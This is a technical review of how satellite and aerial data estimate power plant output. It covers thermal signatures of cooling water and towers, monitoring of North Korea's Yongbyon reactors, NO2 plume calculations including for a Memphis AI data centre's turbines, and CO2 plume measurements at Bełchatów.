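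The camera in these tests stood on a 6-metre mast on a pontoon boat. The method depends on seeing the individual cells, and the measured contrast shrank as the camera rose and its images became coarser. The team also took images from helicopters, at heights of 30 metres to several hundred metres, and found the same relationship in an initial analysis at Robinson. The result can't be applied directly to satellite images, because even a pixel a few metres wide would average over many cells and remove most of the pattern. It also describes heat loss at only one spot, so the analyst would still need to add up the loss over a whole lake.

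### Rivers and the sea

With once-through cooling, the simplest way to calculate waste heat is from the water's flow and how much the plant warms it:

waste heat = flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

A satellite can measure the temperature rise of a plant's cooling water, but not the water's flow rate. Doubling the flow rate would halve the temperature rise without changing the plant's output.

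The temperature rise is also hard to measure unless the image shows the discharge before it mixes. Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this problem in the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*. Once the water has mixed, the analyst has to add up the extra warmth over the whole surface layer, whose depth depends on how hard the wind has stirred it. Some plant designs make this harder, such as Comanche Peak's, where the discharge pipe is about ten metres below the surface.

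In a closed cooling lake, nearly all the waste heat eventually leaves through the surface, but in the sea much of it spreads out and mixes downwards. If the 1.3 GW that the example coal unit puts into its cooling water all escaped through the surface nearby, and the water averaged 2 °C warmer than its surroundings, the same cooling-pond formula would give a warm patch of about 18 km². That is large enough for Landsat, whose thermal pixels are 100 metres wide. But a 1 °C error in the sea's assumed temperature without the plant would change the heat estimate by half.

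Researchers have observed nuclear plants with Landsat since the 1980s, mostly to measure water temperature. *Application of Landsat Thematic Mapper data for coastal thermal plume analysis* compared satellite temperatures with measurements taken in the sea at the Diablo Canyon plant in California on 18 June 1986. *Monitoring nuclear facilities using Landsat-4 thermatic mapper data* proposed regular surveys of a reactor's cooling water to complement more detailed measurements. Neither paper estimated electricity output.

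Thermal images gave no visible advantage in more recent work on coal plants with once-through cooling. In the 2020 on/off tests by Couture and colleagues, models for these plants scored 0.57 to 0.63 with Landsat 8, which has a thermal sensor, and 0.61 to 0.63 with Sentinel-2, which has none. However, the data covered only 36 plants, and the models did not account for how warm water spreads.

### Cooling towers

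A thermal method would be especially useful for mechanical draft towers, which use fans, because the plume models don't cover them. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency funded one because suspected weapons sites often use these towers. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that takes the temperature of the air leaving the tower and searches for the incoming water temperature that would produce it. The software then calculates how much the water cools inside the tower. Multiplying this temperature drop by the flow of water gives the heat released.

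The model was checked against instruments on cooling towers at the Savannah River Site. On one tower with its fan running, the water cooled by 3.18 °C on average and the model's typical error was 0.75 °C, or 24%. With the fan off, the water cooled by only 0.81 °C and the error was 0.72 °C, almost as large as the cooling itself. The analyst therefore has to know whether the fans are running. At a second tower with the fan on, the model's average was 16% too low, compared with 2% for the previous version of the software, so tuning the model for one tower doesn't guarantee accuracy at another.

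These figures leave out the difficulty of measuring the air temperature from orbit. The fan opening in one of the test towers was about 4 metres across. A satellite usually can't separate such an opening from the warm deck and casing around it, and from more than about 45 degrees off vertical, it can't see into the opening at all. The analyst must also supply the water flow. The software can estimate this from the size of the deck, but any percentage error in the flow causes the same percentage error in the heat estimate.

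Natural draft towers are much bigger targets. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, infrared images clearly showed the plume getting cooler as one of the plant's reactors shut down, by about as much as the physics of the tower predicted. Estimating the plume's volume was harder. Estimates from video cameras at three angles were typically 20 to 30% above the simulated volume, and one was double.

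### Frozen lakes

In a cold country, an analyst may be able to estimate a plant's waste heat by measuring how much of its cooling lake stays free of ice. The Department of Energy funded a study of this method at Midland, Michigan, where a gas plant has a much larger lake than it needs because the site was originally meant for a nuclear plant. RIT's *Scientists peer through frozen ‘cooling lake’ to gauge energy production* describes the study's aim as monitoring energy production at power plants in some foreign countries.

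Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio, in *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, simulated the lake over the winter of 2008–2009 and compared the results with the ice cover observed on 16 days. Then they changed the amount of waste heat in the simulation and left the weather as it was:

| Waste heat, relative to actual | Average ice cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 56% |
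| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 6% |

The relationship is nearly linear over most of this range because ice insulates the water. If there is too much ice, the lake loses heat slowly, warms up and melts some of the ice. If there is too little, the lake loses heat quickly and more ice forms.

A difference of one percentage point in average ice cover corresponds to a little under 3% of the plant's waste heat. On the days with observations, ice cover averaged 64%. The simulations gave between 60% and 70%, depending on snow depth and the method for calculating heat radiated by the sky. Errors of 4 to 6 points in ice cover would cause an error of about 11 to 16% in the waste heat estimate, which is smaller than the error in the single-image estimate for Comanche Peak.

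That figure applies only to a winter average. Ice cover at Midland went from about 5% on 16 February to 91% on 24 February, so the ice on any one day mostly reflects the weather. The researchers also knew the plant's real heat output when they ran the simulation. They didn't try to estimate an unknown output from the ice, as an analyst looking at a foreign plant would have to. Most cooling lakes get too much heat for their size to freeze, and RIT describes Midland's as the only one in the United States that freezes.

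### The reactors at Yongbyon

North Korea is the obvious place to try thermal monitoring because it publishes almost nothing about its power plants and many analysts watch its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The older reactor there, known as the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, produces about 25 MW of heat, and a newer light-water reactor is designed for 100 MW of heat. Both discharge warm water into the Kuryong River.

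*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Beyond Parallel project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined 29 sets of Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024. It never found a strong thermal pattern when the reactors were reportedly off. Among the months it lists with a reactor running, the pattern was strong in eight and weak or absent in at least eight, so an analyst relying on these images would have failed to detect a running reactor about half the time.

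The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because only a few months had reported interruptions and so there were few chances for a false alarm. A warm spot in the river in January 2022, which probably came from sunlit rocks and sand at low water, would have been easy to mistake for a discharge. The researchers also lacked the reactors' operating records, so they relied on United Nations reports, interviews and other satellite images to decide when the reactors were on.

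Ha, Jeong and Koh measured the river's temperature at the newer reactor's water intake and discharge points in five Landsat images. On the two days when ordinary images showed a discharge, the outflow was 2.19 to 2.79 °C warmer than the intake. On the other three days the difference was 0.45 to 1.40 °C. Ha and colleagues caution that the difference could be wrong by 2.2 °C, the sum of the 1.1 °C errors at the two points. That is probably too pessimistic, because the points are close together in the same image and the air above them distorts both readings in much the same way, but five images is still a very small sample.

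None of this gives a figure in megawatts, because the waste heat also depends on how much water the reactor pumps. If the true temperature rise was 2.5 °C, the waste heat would be 52 MW at 5 tonnes of water a second and 105 MW at 10 tonnes. Bermudez (2017), in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, had the same problem with the older reactor. Its discharge had kept part of the river free of ice, so the reactor was very likely running, but Bermudez judged it impossible to estimate the power level.

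The most specific power level given in other analyses of the site is "low". *Checks and Balances* (2016), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, found no significant changes in the heat around the older reactor between January 2015 and August 2016. This was consistent with other evidence that the reactor was off or running at very low power. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reported more heat at the uranium enrichment plant but did not establish whether it came from the centrifuges or from maintenance work.

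Yongbyon also has a small thermal power plant. Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, used a Landsat 8 image to report that the plant was giving off heat, and Beyond Parallel found a weak but noticeable pattern there in March 2024. Both findings indicate only whether the plant was running, not how much it was producing.

These results may understate how well thermal monitoring would work for the plants that matter in a national total. A 1 GW coal unit releases about 1.6 GW of waste heat, some 65 times the heat output of Yongbyon's older reactor. Landsat can easily detect a large power station even if it misses a small reactor. But the unknown flow of water remains a problem even with a larger signal.

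### Commercial thermal satellites

In 2023, the British company SatVu made sharper images of Yongbyon available. Its first satellite had thermal pixels about 3.5 metres wide, but it failed that December after about six months in orbit. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) reports heat from both reactors and warm water near a pumping station in images taken between October and December 2023.

38 North's *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used these images to examine the newer reactor. All the evidence indicated that the older reactor was running, since its building was hot, steam was coming from the turbine hall and warm water was flowing into the river. The newer reactor was discharging more and warmer water than the older one, yet its dome and turbine hall were much cooler. The analysts thought it was either running at reduced power or not running yet, with a temporary heater warming the water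 for tests. The difference in building temperature is partly due to construction, because the newer reactor has a concrete shell about 0.9 metres thick and the older one has none. Warm water from the older reactor also drifts downstream towards the newer one's probable intake, which may make the newer reactor's discharge warmer.

Ordinary images were at least as useful as thermal ones for deciding whether the reactor was on. *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating* (Lewis and Schmerler) found water coming from the main outlet in more than fifty consecutive images between 10 October and 21 December 2023, and concluded that the reactor was probably running. SatVu's thermal images covered only three dates in that period. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency believed the reactor had probably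 been shut down since early August 2025, which was consistent with the lack of discharge in satellite images.

At a large power station, pixels this small could show the warm water before it mixes and which fans in a cooling tower are running. Night images would avoid the sun's heating of roofs and riverbanks, and would show whether a plant that looks quiet in the morning runs harder after dark. To estimate output in megawatts, the analyst would still need the water's flow rate, which they could perhaps estimate from the size of the pumps and pipes in photographs taken during construction.

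## Nitrogen dioxide downwind of power plants

Every plant that burns fuel emits exhaust gases, so an analyst who measures them doesn't need to observe a cooling tower or know a river's flow. Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) is one of the easiest exhaust gases to measure from orbit because the surrounding air contains so little of it.

Suppose the example 1 GW coal unit emits 500 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour along with its 900 tonnes of CO2. In a wind of 5 metres per second, its plume might be 5 km wide 15 km downwind. There it would add about 10 grams of CO2 to the 6.5 kg already above each square metre of ground, an increase of 0.15%. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports the average amount of NO2 around a site near Memphis, Tennessee, before a large power plant started up there. The coal unit's plume would add about one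 and a half times that amount.

Sunlight-driven chemistry removes nitrogen oxides from the air within hours, whereas CO2 persists and accumulates. Their short lifetime keeps background levels of nitrogen oxides low, but it also means that some of the plant's emissions are gone before the satellite measures the plume, and the analyst has to estimate how much.

The main instrument for this work is TROPOMI, a spectrometer on the European satellite Sentinel-5P. It has covered the Earth daily since its launch in October 2017, passing over at about 13:30 local time. Its pixels are about 3.5 by 5.5 km, compared with 13 by 24 km at best for the older Ozone Monitoring Instrument (OMI).

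### From a column to an emission rate

Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, calculated emissions from the amount of gas the wind carries through a slice across the plume:

Q = u × q × f ÷ D

D = exp(−x ÷ (u × τ))

- Q is the emission rate of nitrogen oxides (NOx, meaning nitric oxide and NO2 together), weighed as if all of it were NO2.
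- u is the wind speed in the plume.
- q is the line density, the mass of NO2 in each metre of the plume's length.
- f is the ratio of all nitrogen oxides to NO2.
- D is the fraction of the nitrogen oxides that survives to distance x.
- τ is their lifetime, the time in which they fall to 37% of the original amount.

To find q, the analyst first needs the NO2 column. NO2 absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so the amount of missing light shows how much gas lies along the light's path. To convert this into a vertical column, the analyst must assume a height for the gas, because the instrument is less sensitive near the ground. The standard TROPOMI product takes the height from a global model whose cells, about 100 km wide, are too coarse to resolve a plume. Kuhlmann and colleagues added the plume to the model's profile and recalculated the columns, which in one example raised the values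 in the middle of the plume by 30 to 40%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve on top of a sloping background across the first 30 km of the plume, and took the area under the bell as q.

The wind speed comes from a weather dataset and is averaged over the heights where power plant exhaust usually travels. Kuhlmann and colleagues assume an error of 1 metre per second, which changes the estimate by about 20% when the wind speed is 5 metres per second.

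TROPOMI can't measure nitric oxide, which turns into NO2 only as it meets ozone in the surrounding air, so f falls with the plume's age t:

f = 1.31 + 1.6 × exp(−t ÷ 27 minutes)

At the chimney f is 2.9, and in an old plume it is 1.31.

For the example unit, the plume is 50 minutes old at 15 km. That makes f about 1.57, and with a lifetime of 2.5 hours, 1 ÷ D is about 1.40. If the analyst measures a line density of 12.7 grams per metre, then Q = 5 × 12.7 × 1.57 × 1.40 = 140 grams per second, or about 500 kg an hour. In the simulations behind these figures, the lifetime ranged from 1 to 5 hours. If the true lifetime were 1 hour, the real emissions would be about 65% higher than this estimate, and if it were 5 hours, they would be about 15% lower.

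The last step is to divide the emission rate by the emission factor. If a unit emits 500 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour and its emission factor is 0.5 kg per MWh, its output is 1,000 MW. If the operator then fits a better catalyst, emissions might fall to 250 kg an hour with no change in output. An analyst still using 0.5 kg per MWh would conclude that the unit was running at 500 MW and could not detect the mistake from the NO2 data.

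### A test on 18 plants

Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the calculation on six European and twelve American plants with high reported emissions, using TROPOMI data for 2021. When they counted all the large industrial sources within 30 km of each plant, the satellite estimates were on average 9 ± 20% above the reported emissions. The 20% is the spread between plants, not the uncertainty of the average. Kuhlmann and colleagues list the annual figures for each plant, in thousands of tonnes:

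| Plant | Reported, plant only | Reported, within 30 km | Satellite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bełchatów, Poland | 25.8 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Jänschwalde, Germany | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Weisweiler, Germany | 10.0 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Labadie, Missouri | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Martin Lake, Texas | 8.8 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Hunter, Utah | 10.0 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Miami Fort, Ohio | 8.4 | 10.4 | 15.1 |

A regression of the satellite estimates on the reported emissions gave a slope of 1.05 ± 0.17 and an R² of 0.68. With a slope near 1, the estimates show no sign of being pulled towards the middle of the range, as those from the vapour plume models are. This is encouraging for identifying plants running at high output.

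The agreement is worse for single plants. The estimates were 34 ± 34% higher than the reported emissions of the plant alone, because the plume area often contains NO2 from other sources. An analyst who wants one plant's output therefore also needs to know about nearby sources.

As with vapour plumes, more images of the same plants would probably not help much. Each plant had between 38 and 170 usable overpasses in the year. If each overpass had an independent error of about 40%, including both measurement error and variation in the plant's output, the error in the annual average would be only 3 to 7%. Most of the 20% spread must therefore come from errors that persist at each plant, such as neighbouring sources or the wrong chemistry.

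### Why earlier estimates were too low

Earlier satellite estimates were often far below what monitors in the chimneys recorded. Kuhlmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to chemistry corrections that were too small for strong plumes. A global atmospheric model spreads a plant's exhaust over a cell about 200 km wide, which contains plenty of ozone. In a real plume, the nitric oxide uses up the ozone around it, so the remaining nitric oxide takes longer to become NO2 and f stays high.

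The researchers calculated emissions with two sets of corrections, one from a global model with cells of 2 by 2.5 degrees and the other from a detailed local simulation of the air around Jänschwalde. The local corrections gave emissions 58 ± 8% higher than the global ones. Estimates were 9% above the reported figures with the local corrections and 31 ± 12% below them with the global ones.

The researchers derived the local correction from two simulated days in May 2018 at one plant, then applied it to all 18 plants for a whole year. It worked well for those plants, but Kuhlmann and colleagues warn that it needs further testing where the air chemistry differs from that of Europe and the United States. The right correction also depends on how strong the source is. Settings from a simulation of the larger Bełchatów plant would have given values of f about 10% higher. In a country without trustworthy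 chimney monitors, an analyst could not easily tell which correction to use, and the choice would shift the estimates for all the country's plants in the same direction.

### Winter, weak plumes and neighbours

Only 12% of the usable estimates for the European plants and 16% of those for the American plants came from winter, mainly because of cloud. In January 2021, Kozienice in Poland was the only European plant with a usable estimate, and that estimate was a large outlier that the automatic checks failed to reject. Kuhlmann and colleagues filled empty months by interpolating between the months on either side, so the annual figure would barely reflect a plant running unusually hard in a cloudy January.

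Plumes from plants with low emissions can be too faint to see. On one day when Miami Fort was emitting at a rate of 2,300 tonnes a year, or about 260 kg an hour, and the wind was 5 metres per second, no plume was discernible in the image. The example 1 GW unit would emit at roughly that rate after its catalyst upgrade. Leaving such low-emission days out of the average also biases it upwards.

When plumes overlap, the estimate can exceed the combined emissions of their sources. The Huntington and Hunter plants in Utah are about 25 km apart. In one image that contained both plumes, the calculation gave 36,700 tonnes a year, although the two plants' reported emissions total about 17,500. The calculation treats Huntington's fresh exhaust as if it had come all the way from Hunter, so it applies too large a correction for the decay of nitrogen oxides. This problem doesn't arise with CO2, because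 emissions from the two plants just add together.

The European Environment Agency ran into these limits when it tried to use TROPOMI across the continent. *Use of satellite data to assess emissions from Large Combustion Plants* (Montalvo, 2024) reports that the trial covered 607 facilities emitting more than 250 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, but produced estimates for only 35% of them. The estimates for Greece were reasonable, but those for five Austrian plants in 2019 were between 2.6 and 5.2 times the reported emissions. Nearby cities, cloud, strong winds and clusters of sources caused most of the problems. The agency decided that the technique was not yet ready for its purposes, partly because of the cost and manual work involved.

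A 1 GW coal unit emitting 500 kg an hour produces 4,380 tonnes in a full year, far above the agency's threshold, so results for large, isolated coal plants should be better than the trial suggests.

### Comparisons with electricity production

Few researchers have compared NO2 directly with electricity production. Cingiroglu, Deger and colleagues (2021), in *TROPOMI NO2 and SO2 Temporal Changes over Large Point Sources*, did so for nine Turkish coal plants in 2019 and 2020. They averaged the NO2 columns within 6 km of each plant, without correcting for wind or chemistry, and compared the averages with the plant's output. They used only data from May to October, when there were enough clear days and little pollution from home heating.

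The monthly correlation between NO2 and production was 0.45 over all nine plants and 0.71 at the largest, Afşin Elbistan. NO2 therefore explained about 20% and 50% of the variation, respectively. The daily correlation at Afşin Elbistan was only 0.39.

| Plant | Monthly correlation of NO2 with production | Rough NOx emission factor, kg per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Afşin Elbistan | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| Kangal | 0.66 | 1.8 |
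| Silopi | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Soma | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Çayırhan | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Soma Kolin | 0.25 | – |
| Yatağan | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| Kemerköy | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| Yeniköy | −0.45 | 2.0 |

Each correlation uses at most twelve months of data, so anything below about 0.58 could easily be chance. Afşin Elbistan and Kangal, the two plants above that level, both shut down wholly or partly during the study. Much of their correlation may come from the difference between running and not running, which is easier to detect than a change in output. Yeniköy and Kemerköy are within 12 km of each other in hilly country near the coast, and NO2 from one probably affected the readings at the other.

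These results apply more to raw columns than to the full calculation, which removes much of the effect of wind. Kuhlmann and colleagues found better agreement at four American plants whose emissions varied a lot, with monthly r² between 0.51 and 0.84 against chimney monitors. At Jänschwalde, where they had to infer hourly emissions from electricity generation, r² was only about 0.3. The plant's output hardly changed, so there was little variation to explain. The output of a plant that served a data centre day and night would also vary little, so the analyst would have to rely on the level of its emissions, which depends on the emission factor.

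The table's last column suggests how uncertain that factor can be. It shows each plant's 2018 emissions, from a European inventory, divided by its 2019 production. The mismatch in years may explain the very high value for Afşin Elbistan. But even without that plant, the factors differ fivefold among one country's coal plants.

### From nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide

CO2 per MWh varies much less than nitrogen oxides per MWh, so converting nitrogen oxides into CO2 first might seem better. Liu, Duncan, Krotkov and colleagues (2020) did this in *A methodology to constrain carbon dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants*. They estimated nitrogen oxides from OMI data averaged over three summers at a time, then divided by the ratio of nitrogen oxides to CO2 for the type of coal.

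The study started with 21 large American plants far from cities and other sources, and got valid results throughout 2005 to 2017 for eight. At these eight, the nitrogen oxide estimates differed from the chimney monitors by 0 ± 33% and the CO2 estimates by 8 ± 41%. At one of them, Rockport in Indiana, generation fell by 25% after about 2012 and monitored emissions fell by 26%, but the satellite estimate fell by 45%, so an analyst relying on it would have greatly overestimated the decline in output.

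The ratios came from American chimney monitors. In 2005, plants without catalysts emitted 1.7 kg of nitrogen oxides per tonne of CO2 when burning bituminous coal, 1.3 kg with subbituminous coal and 0.91 kg with lignite. By 2016 the ratio for bituminous coal had fallen 31% because operators had improved their boilers. An analyst who applied the 2005 ratio to a bituminous plant in 2016 would underestimate its CO2, and so its generation, by 31%.

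Converting to CO2 only moves the uncertainty in the emission factor into the conversion ratio, which also changes with burners and catalysts. For plants with catalysts, Liu and colleagues recommend using the reported removal efficiency, but in a country whose figures are in doubt, that number may be as unreliable as the generation data. Only one of their eight test plants had a catalyst, so the test hardly covered such plants.

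Liu and colleagues tested the method abroad on Matimba, a large coal plant in South Africa without catalysts. They put the uncertainty of its CO2 estimate at 81%, partly because they had to use the American ratio. Their nitrogen oxide estimate for about 2010 was 65% below the figure in a global emissions database. That figure was also an estimate, based on a share of national fuel use and a standard emission factor, so it isn't clear which was closer to the plant's actual emissions.

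The errors are more tolerable only when the plant is isolated and has high emissions and known burners. Liu and colleagues estimate that the ratio is accurate to about 15% for American plants without catalysts. Combining this with the typical error of about 22% in the study by Kuhlmann and colleagues gives 27%. For a plant with a capacity factor of 0.6, this is an error of about 0.16, close to the 0.14 typical of annual estimates from vapour plumes outside the training data.

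### Hourly measurements

On a grid with a lot of solar power, TROPOMI's single daily pass near midday can mislead in the same way as morning images of vapour plumes. Three newer instruments can measure NO2 every hour of daylight because they sit in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator. *Capability demonstration of a JEDI-based system for TEMPO assimilation* (2025) gives launch years of 2020 for GEMS, which covers much of Asia, and 2023 for TEMPO, which covers North America. The third, Sentinel-4, is the European counterpart.

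Hourly images let an analyst follow a plant's output through the day and use short gaps in the clouds. They also make it possible to relax the usual assumption that the plume is steady. Sun, Saju and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO* by using the change in NO2 from one hour to the next. Across 14 American plants and more than 15,500 hours of estimates, this improved the correlation with chimney monitors at ten of the plants, but the estimates were still about four times too low.

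Part of the shortfall comes from the satellite columns. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Top-Down Estimates of U.S. NOx Emissions*, compared TEMPO and TROPOMI with ground instruments and found the satellite columns 9 to 12% too low. The bias is probably larger in a narrow, concentrated plume. TEMPO is also less sensitive to pollution near the ground in the early morning, as Nawaz, Huber and colleagues (2025) found in *A comparative analysis of TEMPO NO2 remote sensing*. Because the satellite instruments depend on reflected sunlight, they cannot measure a plant's output at night.

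### Two estimates for one data centre

The power plant near Memphis that Gauld and colleagues studied supplies Colossus 2, an AI data centre belonging to SpaceXAI. The plant consists of temporary gas turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By the summer of 2026 it had 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.8 GW, and only 14 of them had catalysts.

Gauld and colleagues averaged TEMPO images over two-week periods, rotating each image so the wind blew in the same direction. They subtracted the NO2 pattern from before the turbines arrived, which removed most of the city's own pollution. They tested the method on seven plants with chimney monitors, found that it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, and corrected for this. A plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour.

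Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, also detected the plant in TEMPO data. The rise in NO2 around it was the most anomalous among 656 American urban locations, and it grew as the operator added turbines. But they estimated emissions from the turbine list, operating hours and emission factors for each model, rather than from the satellite data. Their estimate for April to July was 216 kg an hour, a quarter of the satellite figure.

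The periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain a fourfold gap. The correction factor does not explain it either, since the satellite estimate was already 489 kg an hour before correction. Qiang and colleagues' figures imply an average output of about 590 MW and a fleet-wide emission factor of about 0.37 kg per MWh. Dividing 870 kg an hour by that factor would give an output of about 2.4 GW, more than the plant's capacity.

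Either the satellite estimate is too high or the turbines emitted far more per MWh than tests of similar machines suggest. Those tests and the gas deliveries to the site together imply emissions of 181 to 309 kg an hour in late summer, which favours the lower figure unless the turbines were unusually dirty. Gauld and colleagues calculated an emission factor of 0.93 kg per MWh for the turbines without catalysts by assuming that they ran at full capacity. At the lower output in Qiang and colleagues' inventory, the same emissions would mean about 1.9 kg per MWh.

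TEMPO showed that a large new plant was running and roughly when it grew, but not how much electricity it produced. Even this was possible only because the plant lacked catalysts. Qiang and colleagues put emissions at 0.46 kg per MWh without catalysts and 0.04 kg with them. The permanent plant planned for the site, with a capacity of about 1.24 GW, has a permit to emit roughly 47 kg an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say is too little for their method to detect.

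### Checking China's reported sulfur dioxide

Satellites can also test whether a country's reports about its power plants are believable. In the best-known example, *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examined how sulfur dioxide (SO2) emissions changed when stricter limits took effect in July 2014. The study used hourly readings from chimney monitors at 256 coal plants in four provinces, which China required the plants to publish.

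The comparison with OMI data covers 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power plant capacity within 35 km of it. Reported SO2 fell by 36.8% after the deadline, and satellite-measured SO2 by 18.3%. A smaller fall is expected in the satellite data because the satellite also measures SO2 from other sources nearby.

The plants' reports and the satellite data differed most where the limits were strictest. In most areas the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust, and reported SO2 fell by 32.5%, compared with 20.8% in the satellite data. In the most polluted and populous regions the limit fell to 50 milligrams. Plants there reported a drop of 51%, but the satellite data showed no significant change.

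The plants with the largest gap also had the most to gain from understating their emissions, which is good reason to suspect false reporting but doesn't prove it at any particular plant. Other sources within 35 km could have hidden a real improvement, although the main results held up in checks for this.

De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, found that satellite NO2 trends over 18 heavily polluted areas in China also agreed well with the government's nitrogen oxide inventories up to 2014.

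Neither check tested reported generation, and emissions can fall without a drop in generation. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* estimates that pollution controls were eventually removing about 80% of the SO2 that China's coal would otherwise have released. The chimney monitors that Karplus and colleagues used record the concentration of SO2 in the exhaust, not its total mass, so a plant could double both its output and its SO2 emissions while accurately reporting the same concentration.

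## Carbon dioxide plumes

Carbon dioxide is more closely tied to how much fuel a power plant burns than any other gas in its exhaust. Unlike nitrogen oxides, it needs no correction for chemistry, so an analyst can calculate a plant's output from its measured CO2 emissions using only an emission factor. Measuring those emissions is difficult because even a large plant's plume is hard to distinguish from background CO2.

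### How small the signal is

The example unit emits 900 tonnes of CO2 an hour, or 250 kg a second. A wind of 5 metres per second spreads each second's emissions along 5 metres of air, so a plume 5 km wide contains 10 grams of the unit's CO2 per square metre, the figure used in the comparison with NO2. Researchers usually express CO2 columns in parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules per million molecules of dry air. One ppm is about 15.5 grams per square metre, so the plume adds about 0.6 ppm to a background of more than 420 ppm.

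Many satellite estimates of power plant CO2 come from two NASA instruments, the Orbiting Carbon Observatories 2 and 3 (OCO-2 and OCO-3). *A method for estimating localized CO2 emissions* (Fuentes Andrade, Buchwitz and colleagues, 2023) puts both the CO2 increase in a typical power plant plume and the noise in a single measurement at around 1 ppm. The example unit's plume would therefore be a little weaker than the noise.

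Averaging over many pixels reduces random error. A stretch of plume 30 km long covers about 40 OCO-3 pixels, and if each has an independent error of 1 ppm, the average is off by about 0.16 ppm, a quarter of the signal. But averaging does not reduce errors that neighbouring pixels share. If the analyst sets the background 0.1 ppm too high, for example, the emission estimate falls by about 16%.

OCO-2, launched in 2014, measures a strip at most 10 km wide, so it rarely crosses a given plant's plume. OCO-3 has been on the International Space Station since 2019. Its movable mirror can sweep an area about 80 km across in two minutes, which produces a map of the plume rather than one slice through it. The station also passes at a different time each day, which reduces the time-of-day bias that affects morning images. But both instruments measure reflected sunlight, so they can't observe a plant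 at night, and OCO-3 covers only latitudes up to about 52 degrees, which excludes the plants around Moscow, for example.

### From a plume to an emission rate

Nassar, Moeini and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking CO2 emission reductions from space*, fitted a model plume to the measurements. The model assumes that CO2 spreads sideways in a bell-shaped curve that widens downwind:

V = F ÷ (√(2π) × σ × u) × exp(−y² ÷ 2σ²)

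σ = a × (x ÷ 1,000 m)^0.894

- V is the extra CO2 above each square metre, in grams.
- F is the emission rate, in grams per second.
- u is the wind speed at the height of the plume.
- y is the distance from the plume's centre line, and x the distance downwind.
- σ describes the plume's width, and a depends on how turbulent the air is.

For the example unit, with σ at 2 km, the model gives 10 grams per square metre on the centre line.

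Nassar and colleagues calculated the background by averaging the pixels within 30 km of the plant, excluding the plume and a narrow margin around it. They took the wind from two weather datasets, rotated it by up to 45 degrees until the model best matched the map, and scaled F to fit the measured increase.

Fuentes Andrade and colleagues instead added up the CO2 passing through slices across the plume:

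F = sum of (w × Δρ × Δl)

Here w is the wind speed at right angles to the slice, Δρ is the extra CO2 per square metre in each pixel, and Δl is the length of the slice inside that pixel. For the example unit, the emission rate is 5 metres per second × 10 grams per square metre × 5,000 metres = 250,000 grams per second, or 900 tonnes an hour. They repeated this about every 200 metres between 5 and 35 km downwind and averaged the results. The CO2 at the far end of the plume left the chimney one to three hours earlier, so the estimate reflects output over that period rather than at a single moment.

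In both methods, as with NO2, the emission estimate is proportional to the wind speed, so a wind speed that is 25% too high makes the estimate 25% too high. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues allow for a wind error of 0.5 metres per second, which is 10% in a wind of 5 metres per second. Nassar and colleagues use the difference between their two weather datasets as the error. That difference can be far smaller than the true error, since the two datasets may agree by chance.

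### Ten passes over one plant

Bełchatów in Poland is an unusually easy target because it has a capacity of 5,102 MW, few other sources of CO2 nearby, and public hourly generation figures. It also burns lignite, which emits more CO2 per MWh than hard coal. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues divided its 2018 emissions of 38.4 million tonnes by its generation of 32.5 TWh to get an emission factor of 1.18 tonnes per MWh. An analyst who didn't know the fuel and used the example unit's 0.9 tonnes per MWh would overestimate Bełchatów's output by 31%.

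Nassar and colleagues analysed one OCO-2 pass from 2017 and OCO-3 maps from nine dates between 2020 and 2022. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues analysed maps from eight of those dates and one later date. They rejected the map from 27 June 2022 because too little of the plume remained after they removed poor-quality data. The table converts both teams' emission estimates to electrical output at 1.18 tonnes per MWh. For the OCO-3 dates, reported output is the average over the one to three hours before the pass.

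| Date | Reported output, MW | Plume fit (Nassar), MW | Slices (Fuentes Andrade), MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2017 | 4,755 | 3,500 | – |
| 10 April 2020 | 3,774 | 2,900 | 3,100 |
| 17 April 2020 | 3,217 | 2,700 | 3,100 |
| 18 June 2021 | 3,709 | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| 19 June 2021 | 3,714 | 2,600 | 4,100 |
| 20 June 2021 | 1,936 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 8 October 2021 | 2,793 | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| 9 October 2021 | 1,889 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
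| 24 June 2022 | 3,208 | 3,400 | 3,300 |
| 13 October 2022 | 2,754 | – | 2,700 |

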